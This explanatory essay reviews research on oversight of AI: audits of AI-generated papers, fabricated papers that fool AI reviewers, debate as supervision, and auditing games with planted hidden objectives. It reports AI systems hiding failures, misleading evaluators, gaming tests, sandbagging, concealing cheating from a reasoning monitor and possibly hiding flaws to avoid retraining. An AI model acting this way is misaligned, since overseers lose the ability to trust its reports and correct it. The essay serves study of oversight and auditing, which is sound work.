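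## Reviewing AI-generated research from the paper alone and from its logs and code

An AI system that carries out research can save every command, every version of its code and every result, including the results it left out of the paper. Researchers call this record a *trace log*. Hospitals rarely keep such a complete record of how their staff ran a trial. A reviewer who has the log and the code can compare the paper with the work behind it, so AI-generated research is a convenient subject for measuring how much records help reviewers detect errors and fraud.

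In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for four faults in research produced by two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems use language models to plan experiments, write and run the code, and produce a paper. The researchers then tested whether a language model could detect the faults with and without the logs and code.

### Four faults that a paper can hide

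The systems worked on an invented problem, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a fixed rule. Luo and colleagues had built the data themselves, so they knew things about it that a reader of the finished papers could not.

*Inappropriate benchmark selection* means testing a method on datasets that make it look good. The systems could choose from 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 was shown the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices were from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it was not. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the datasets listed first.

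*Data leakage* means letting information from the test data into training, so that the score overstates how well a method would do on new data. To test for this, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels at random, so a method without leakage should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no leakage, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in 4 of its 20 runs. They traced such scores to the system's tendency to replace the supplied data with a smaller sample or with new data it had made up, which the papers did not always disclose. A reader who didn't know about the wrong labels would have seen nothing contradictory in such a high score.

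*Metric misuse* means reporting whichever measure of success looks best. The systems had two equally valid measures to choose from. Agent Laboratory reported only one of them in all 20 runs when that measure came first in its instructions, but reported both in 17 of 20 runs when the other measure came first. The choice seems to have depended more on this order than on the results, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse.

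*Post-hoc selection* means trying several methods on the test data and reporting only the best result. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate 49% of the time after the swap and never before it. Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time after the swap and 1% before. Test scores are partly luck, so if five equally good methods are scored with the same amount of random error, the highest score will be about 1.2 standard deviations too high on average. A paper that reports only the best result can look just like one whose researchers tested a single method.

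### The same auditor with and without the records

For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, as the auditor. They told it which fault to look for and gave it rules for recognising it. In one condition the model received only the task description and the paper, and in the other it also received the trace logs and code.

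| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with records | Detection rate, paper alone | Detection rate, with records | False alarm rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
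| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did barely better than chance. Access to the logs and code raised its detection rate by 31 points and lowered its false alarm rate by 14 points, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more papers. A later version of the study is cited with accuracies of 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code, a somewhat larger gain.

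The improvement on each of the four faults is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the published p-values, all below 10⁻⁷, look too small for 200 projects per condition. For benchmark selection, the same test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.002.

Access to logs and code improved detection of leakage the most, probably because of how Luo and colleagues introduced it. The systems had not leaked test data on their own, so the researchers edited the code to put the test set into the training set, then changed the logs to match. They don't describe changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, the leakage was hidden from anyone who read only those, but the code still showed which rows went into which file.

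Benchmark selection was the easiest fault to detect from the paper, presumably because papers list the datasets they use. But deciding whether a dataset is too easy for the question takes some judgment, which may be why the auditor still wrongly flagged 42% of sound projects after reading the records.

Half the projects in this test were faulty. If only 10% were, a flag from the auditor with records would be right about 22% of the time. A project this auditor approved would have about a 3% chance of being faulty, compared with 9.6% for one approved from the paper alone.

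The experiment probably overstates how well the auditor would do with records in practice. The researchers told it which fault to look for and made sure the logs were truthful. Nobody tested a system that kept a misleading log. But a stronger model might find more in the same files. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

### Auditors who read the same files and disagree

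Records help only if the auditor notices what is in them. *ReproBridge* (2026) tested AI models that tried to reproduce published machine-learning results from the original code. A reproduction could give the right number for the wrong reason. In one case, a model substituted something else for what the task required, but its measured running times still fell within the accepted range. Only evidence of what the model had executed could reveal the substitution.

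Two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, inspected every reproduction whose numbers matched. Of 838 matching results from Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Codex ruled 51 invalid and Claude only 4. Of 805 from an older model, Sonnet 4.6, Codex ruled 63 invalid and Claude 41. Claude may have accepted the Sonnet models' methods more readily because all three models come from Anthropic, but that would not explain why it was so much stricter with the older one. Sonnet 5's success rate would be 81.0% based on Claude's rulings and 76.5% based on Codex's.

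Having the code isn't always enough, because a reviewer also needs to know what it was supposed to do. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) gave AI auditors scientific code and a written description of the task, but withheld the tests that scientists had written to check the code. Of the 81 faulty pieces of code, 7 went undetected in all sixteen readings in one condition, and 19 did in another. Two raters agreed that most of these (4 of the 7 and 13 of the 19) could not be settled from the description.

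Suppose a description asks for the average energy of a set of particles, and the code divides by the number of particles when the scientist wanted a weighted average. Nothing in the description shows that the code is wrong, but asking the scientist one question would reveal the error. Some of the benchmark's tests are also faulty, so a few of the pieces that every auditor passed may have been correct.

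### Reviewers that voice doubts and accept the paper

Most AI reviewers, like most human ones, still receive only the paper. To test what happens when someone exploits this, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (*BadScientist*, 2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. The model invented the results, graphed them and wrote up the rest in the usual format. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed and scored the papers.

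Jiang and colleagues ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to set score thresholds for acceptance. At the strict threshold, the reviewers would accept about the same share of papers as the conference did (32%). The second threshold was slightly looser.

| How GPT-5 made the paper persuasive | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer doubted its integrity |
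|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacular improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Flattering comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a concealed gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Invented papers with spectacular results did about twice as well as real submissions. A careful mathematician could find the gap in the proof by reading the paper. Invented results are harder to catch this way, because GPT-5 could make them agree with one another and reviewers had no experiment to compare them with.

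The reviewers often recommended papers even when they had raised concerns about their integrity. When o3 raised such a concern, it still gave the paper an acceptable score 26% to 52% of the time, depending on the technique. For three of the six techniques, o4-mini did so every time, but this represents only a few papers because it rarely raised concerns.

Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of evaluating critically. They may be right, but a reviewer with only the paper also cannot confirm a suspicion. An editor could resolve the doubt by asking for the code and logs, but the reviewers in this experiment could not ask for them.

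Telling the models to look for fabrication helped little. In a set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, o3 flagged 98% of the invented ones when looking for fabrication was its only task, but also 84% of the real ones. When it also wrote a full review, it flagged 82% of the invented papers and 45% of the real ones. The other two models ranged from 45% to 56% accuracy. GPT-5 had written all the invented papers, so even o3's better result may reflect a response to their style rather than an ability to detect invented data.

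Asking for this check also raised the share of papers accepted at the strict threshold from 28% to 44%. The design suggests that this figure covers the whole mixed set, so some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers. Either way, the warnings did not make the scores stricter. Jiang and colleagues recommend not accepting a paper with an integrity warning unless a senior reviewer overrides it.

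### AI reviewers that can open the code

Newer models with more access are much better reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could read the supplementary files, search the web and run code. About three quarters of the papers came with source code.

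The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The last column shows the share that passed all three tests.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
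| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. The comparison may favour the AI reviewers somewhat, because they were limited to five criticisms per paper and could leave out weaker ones, whereas human reviewers made nearly nine on average.

One paper described a method for simulating how molecules move, which repeatedly solved an equation involving a matrix. As the simulation added similar molecular shapes, the matrix could become nearly singular, which makes the solution unreliable or impossible to compute. The manuscript mentioned no safeguard, but researchers often leave such details out, so someone reading only the paper could only have asked whether one existed. An AI reviewer opened the source code and found that it passed the matrix to a standard routine without any check. Running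 the same step on a singular matrix produced an error. This established a weakness in the software, but not that any result in the paper was wrong.

Kim and colleagues did not test the AI reviewers without the code, so we can't tell how much access to it affected their performance. They also measured the quality of what reviewers wrote, not how many of a paper's faults they found. About 26% of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct. But three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms that human reviewers made. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two humans did, so a panel of three models provides less variety than its size suggests.

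Access to the files also did not make up for missing domain knowledge. Most of the incorrect criticisms made by AI came from three weaknesses: having a poor grasp of methods specific to a subfield, losing track of material across long files, and treating minor issues as serious. Only the second is a failure to use the files.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, handled all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. People who have worked on a question for months know which explanations they have ruled out and what a convincing answer would need, but they may also favour their own approach. Two cases can't show how often AI research fails this kind of review.

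### When a review becomes a training reward

Reviews can affect how models are trained as well as which work is accepted. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people score or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they prefer more likely. Developers also use other models as judges. If the reviewer can't see a fault in an output, training can teach the model to repeat it.

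A developer might reward a research agent each time Luo's auditor passed its work. With the paper alone, the auditor passed 53% of the projects with leakage and 44% of those without, a difference small enough to be chance. Leaking test data would therefore improve the agent's reported scores without reducing its reward. With the logs and code, the auditor passed 17% of the projects with leakage and 78% of those without, so the agent would have a strong incentive to avoid leakage.

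Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the general theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that evaluators see only part of what an AI system does, form a belief about the rest, and give feedback based on that belief. For a system that behaves in a certain way (its *policy*, π), let *J*(π) be the true average value of its work and *J*obs(π) the average value that evaluators believe it has. Let *E*⁺(π) be the average amount by which they overestimate the work and *E*⁻(π) the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

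*J*obs(π) = *J*(π) + *E*⁺(π) − *E*⁻(π)

Training maximises *J*obs because its only feedback is the evaluators' beliefs. If the resulting policy is truly worse than the best available one, it must have a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call raising *E*⁺ *deceptive inflation*. For example, an agent installing software might suppress the error messages so that a failed installation looks clean. They call lowering *E*⁻ *overjustification*, in which an agent puts effort into making good work look good instead of into the work itself.

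In an invented example, a research agent's experiments succeed 60% of the time, and evaluators who see only the paper give 1 point for a success and 0 for a reported failure. An agent that reports its failures averages 0.6 points, while one that disguises every failure as a success averages 1.0. If a disguised failure really has a value of −1 because it misleads other researchers, the second agent's work has an average value of only 0.2, and evaluators overestimate it by 0.8. An agent that took more care and succeeded 90% of the time would average 0.9 if it reported its failures, still less than the agent that hides them. Disguising a failure is also usually easier than producing a real success.

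Evaluators who suspect this could give less credit to every successful-looking paper, but honest successes would lose the same amount. Lang and colleagues also considered a developer who knows exactly what the evaluators can see and corrects for it. Sometimes the developer can then work out from the feedback what the evaluators value. In other cases, two different sets of values would produce identical feedback, and more feedback would not distinguish them.

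Some AI agents already report failed work as successful, so they don't have to learn to hide failures from scratch. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a research system of six agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, that declared success despite obvious failures. This may have been overconfidence, but if evaluators had scored only the finished papers, training on those scores would have reinforced it just as it would reinforce a deliberate lie.

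Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to earn approval on reading questions and programming tasks. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote to check them. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer and were limited more by time than by missing records, so training can exploit visible faults that are hard to find as well as hidden ones.

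When an evaluator reads the logs, an agent that writes its own log can earn approval either by doing the work properly or by writing a log that makes it look proper. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a model monitoring a coding agent's written reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only its actions. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the agent heavily on that reward, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

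A developer can make this harder by having separate software record the commands and file changes in a log the agent can't edit, and by rerunning the final code on data the agent has never seen. The developer can also keep some checks out of the reward. The agent then has no training incentive to defeat those checks, so they can still show whether its apparent improvement is real.

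## Whether AI debaters can supply what a judge does not know

A reviewer with an hour can't read the log of an AI agent's month of work, even if the log is complete and accurate. The agent could pick out the parts that matter, but a reviewer who relies on its selection is like an auditor who relies on management's explanation of the accounts. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a solution. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right.

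### How debate and consultancy work

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a version of debate that later experiments adapted. The judge receives a question about a short story and two possible answers, one of them correct. Two debaters have read the story, but the judge hasn't.

1. Each debater receives one answer to defend, at random.
2. The judge writes down how likely each answer seems before hearing any arguments.
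3. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each has 750 characters, up to 250 of which can be quotations. Passages that match the story word for word appear highlighted, so the judge knows they are genuine.
4. The judge updates the probabilities and can ask questions. The debaters then reply in turn.
5. The judge decides after each round whether to continue or stop.

The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Continuing for another round lowers the score of a judge who is 90% sure of the correct answer as much as dropping to 87% would, so continuing makes sense only if the judge expects to learn something. Each debater's score depends only on the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer.

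In *consultancy*, a single expert defends one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. The consultant gets twice as much space per round as a debater, so the judge can receive as much text as in a debate.

An example in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) shows why the opponent matters. In a science fiction story, an alien ship has trapped its human passengers. Suppose a judge who hasn't read the story must decide whether the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters.

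The debater defending the second answer quotes the ship begging a passenger not to hurt himself, because its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. The quotation is genuine, and the debater argues that bounty hunters would want their captives undamaged. The opponent then quotes another line from the ship, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you", and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

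No quotation can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But if it did mention them, the first debater could refute the claim by quoting a single line, and would have every reason to do so. If the debater quotes no such line, the judge has good reason to believe the opponent. A consultant defending the same wrong answer could quote the ship's plea, leave out the line about questioning the passengers, and answer each of the judge's questions with another genuine quotation.

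Selective quotation is risky in a debate because the opponent can quote what the first debater left out. But the opponent has to notice the omission, and the judge has to understand why it matters. The judge also needs a way to verify quotations, since a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

### Early experiments with stories

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. People answered questions about the story better when they also received short quotations chosen by writers who had read it, but adding the writers' arguments for each answer did not help further. The writers wrote their arguments independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the argument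 for the wrong answer.

The two-turn experiment added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% when they had counter-arguments as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In both experiments the judges could search the story themselves, so they depended less on the arguments for information.

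Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. Their debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. On average, they saw only 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy, so debate's advantage did not come from revealing more text.

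Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate made it harder to hide evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were correct 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and defended wrong answers poorly. A stronger AI system might deceive judges more often as a consultant, so this result doesn't show that an opponent is unnecessary.

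*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear gain with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo generated 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive.

| What the judge received | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
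| Debate | 76% | 88% |

AI judges that could read the whole story were right 92.5% of the time. We expect judges that read only a debate transcript to be right less often, even with good debaters, because the transcript leaves out most of the story.

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasiveness helped debaters arguing for the correct answer more than those arguing for the wrong one, perhaps because good evidence was easier to find for the correct answer.

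Letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Skilled questioning helped interviewers expose cheats in a trivia game, but a debater already faces an opponent who has access to the same story and a strong reason to challenge false claims, so the judge's questions may have added little.

### Missing facts and missing ability

A judge may know less than a debater because they lack information, such as when they haven't read the story being debated, or because they have all the information but can't work out the answer. Debate can give the first kind of judge new facts, but it can only help the second kind make better use of the facts they already have.

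Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters and judges differed only in access to information. A person overseeing an advanced AI system might lack both its records and the mathematics needed to understand them, so debate's success with judges who couldn't read the story doesn't show that it would be enough for that person.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Debate helped these judges do better than they did on their own, but not better than judges who could read the article. In the other six sets, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, judges and debaters had the same material, and debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering the questions themselves.

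Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is an easy baseline because it makes the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. When they let consultants choose their own answers, judges were just as likely to believe a wrong choice as a correct one. Judges were better at rejecting a wrong choice when an opponent argued against it. This difference matters if developers use the verdicts as a training reward.

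Training against an opponent may also improve the arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), judges became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger. One test compared single-round debate with single-round *double consultancy*, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. These formats are identical for the judge, but judges were more accurate with models that had trained as debaters. These models seem to have learned to make arguments that hold up against the other side's.

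### When the judge can see the answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared consultancy and debate without a hidden source. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The judge could see both the problem and the answer. In consultancy, the strong model defended its answer alone. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree, so neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

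Elasky and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
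|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are too large to attribute to chance, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In these pairings, debate raised the detection rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points without noticeably raising the false alarm rate.

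In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Both problems occurred together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For example, a critic might point the judge to a fault already visible in a program by naming an input on which the program fails. The judge can then confirm the fault by working through that input, without hearing more from either side.

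### When people judge unfamiliar claims

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions.

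Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy produced no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%). The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. The 16-point gain from debate is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the debate group started low and guessing again would have raised its score to about 50%. A group of 92 people who only guessed would also score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time.

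Participants in another condition read a debate and then discussed it in a group. Their accuracy had already risen from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. This gain was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but it makes a real, modest benefit more plausible.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably had most of the facts already, unlike the human judges.

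The human judges therefore faced an information gap even though the experiment hid no document from them. Because the debaters had no common source, they could not offer verified quotations, and the judges had to decide which of two confident accounts to believe. This may be one reason they did so much worse than Khan's human judges, although the questions and participants also differed.

Training on debate can also teach debaters the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts provide the reward. Debate training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. But debaters had more difficulty learning to convince the judge of a correct solution than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's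 blind spots. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what debaters can do.

### What the proofs guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove that a weak judge can rely on a strong AI system. They build on *interactive proofs*, a branch of computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true.

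*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one such protocol, developed by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Debater A claims that a long procedure, which may include questions to people, would probably end in "yes". A goes through the procedure and states the probability of each next result. Debater B can stop at any step and object that the probability is wrong. The judge then tests only that step, collecting new human judgments if needed, and decides who was right. If B never objects, the result of the final step decides the debate.

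If A's claim is true, A has a strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time against any opponent. The judge doesn't have to carry out the whole procedure. However, the proof assumes a limit, measured by a number *K*, on how much small errors at individual steps can change the final result. The number of samples the judge needs of the disputed step grows with the square of *K*, and is more than 19 million even when *K* is 1. A practical version might need far fewer, but would require its own guarantee.

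The protocol also gives everyone access to the same human judgments and treats them as the standard for the right answer. It therefore addresses a judge's lack of time to do all the work, but not facts that people have no way to find out.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a single AI system that makes a claim and a person who checks it, sometimes making mistakes. The person repeatedly chooses a detail to check. They reject the claim if a check fails and accept it once enough checks pass. If they reach the limit on checks first, they reject it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of the person accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the AI system says.

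The guarantee requires known limits on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. One of their examples is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as a speaker being free at a certain time, and the organiser picks one at random for each check. If the schedule breaks one requirement, the organiser needs 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Checking all 100 in order would be quicker and would always find it. If the schedule breaks ten requirements, 29 random checks are enough. Random checks therefore save work only when a false claim would fail many of them.

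Some mathematical claims have this property. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can use a random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five independent tests would let a wrong product through at most 3% of the time. But if the person made mistakes in 10% of the tests, that limit would rise to about 8%, and a correct product could have as little as a 59% chance of passing all five. With more tests, the person would accept fewer wrong products but also reject more correct ones.

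Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often people make such mistakes, and their simulations used only AI systems. The organiser's checks also depend on the conference records, so a schedule can pass every check and still fail because a speaker has another commitment and hasn't told anyone.

### True statements and missing facts

Even if a debate produces the right verdict and every statement in it is accurate, debaters can choose which true things to say. Holland and colleagues analyse a debater who uses this freedom to influence what the judge believes about a second matter. In their model, the debater shifts each reported probability slightly up or down depending on that matter. Each shift is too small to make the debater lose the debate, but the total information they convey can grow with every round.

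Suppose two debaters argue over whether a company has overstated its profits. One proves that it has, using genuine transactions, but always picks transactions approved by the same manager when others would work just as well. The judge reaches the right verdict about the profits but also begins to suspect the manager. The opponent could point out that the examples were selected this way, but has little reason to, because it doesn't affect who wins.

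Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent also look for shifts that persist over several rounds. This would limit selective disclosure without preventing every kind, and it would give the judge more work. Their mathematical model shows that such influence is possible, but not how often AI debaters would attempt it.

Debate also can't reveal a fact that neither debater knows. Two debaters who had only the manuscript of the stem cell trial could not have told a judge that its blood test values repeated every 101 rows. With the data file, one might have found the pattern and quoted the rows. But if the trial's researchers had forged a file without repeats, both debaters could have misled the judge while quoting it accurately.

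Sometimes a debater knows a fact but has no reason to disclose it. If both proposed answers are wrong, neither debater gains by saying so. Two copies of the same model might also both have a reason to conceal something, such as a flaw that would lead their developer to retrain them. Rewarding only the winner gives each copy a reason to expose the other, but their reason for secrecy may be stronger. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that debate can extract everything debaters know. When both debaters stay silent, the judge can learn the fact only from a source outside the debate, such as a log that neither of them can edit.

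## What outside auditors of AI developers can establish with limited access

The developer of an AI system controls access to most of the sources that a judge could check outside a debate, including the model's internal workings, its training data, its activity logs and the staff who built it. Outside auditors see only what the developer agrees to share, which is often just the model's answers to their questions.

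### From queries to staff interviews

With *black-box* access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs, usually through the API (application programming interface) that customers' software uses. *Grey-box* access adds some intermediate results, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes while turning an input into an output.

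Suppose an auditor asks a model whether a statement is true and the model answers "yes". With black-box access, the auditor sees only that word. With grey-box access, the auditor might learn that the model gave "yes" a probability of 52%. With white-box access, the auditor can compare the model's activations with those from earlier answers known to be honest or false.

An auditor can't learn how a developer behaves from access to its model alone. To find out whether managers ignored a warning, for example, the auditor needs documents, logs and interviews. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that audits of leading developers should cover the whole organisation, with access to training processes, governance records and staff as well as models.

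Even with only black-box access, auditors can have more inputs to test than they have time for. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random inputs has about a 10% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 inputs. An auditor who already knows what triggers the misbehaviour may need to try only one.

### Models with planted objectives

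In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published an auditing game in which they trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

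Four teams are too few to show how much access matters. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among the four would fall on the API team a quarter of the time. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which might reveal an objective even to someone who can't interpret the weights.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

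| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a second model that wrote varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a second model that set up conversations in which the audited model wrote the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a second model that wrote varied openings for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and reports from an automated audit | 30.9% |
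| Chat, and a white-box tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, but they still required more access than a typical customer has, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the start of a model's reply or have the model continue raw text.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing. The auditor sometimes had the right clue and didn't use it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. A tool that reads activations pointed to features connected with competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

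AuditBench therefore weakens the claim that auditors need access to a model's internals, but it doesn't overturn the result of the human game. None of its tools gave the auditor the training data, and a stronger auditor might have learned more from the activations. Every model also had a hidden problem, so the experiment can't show how often the auditor would have wrongly reported a problem in a sound model.

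*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors classified one model in five correctly when they could prompt the models and examine their internals, and two in five when they could also train them. Knowing what to look for can matter as much as access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits missed a loyalty planted in a model unless the auditor knew whom the model was loyal to.

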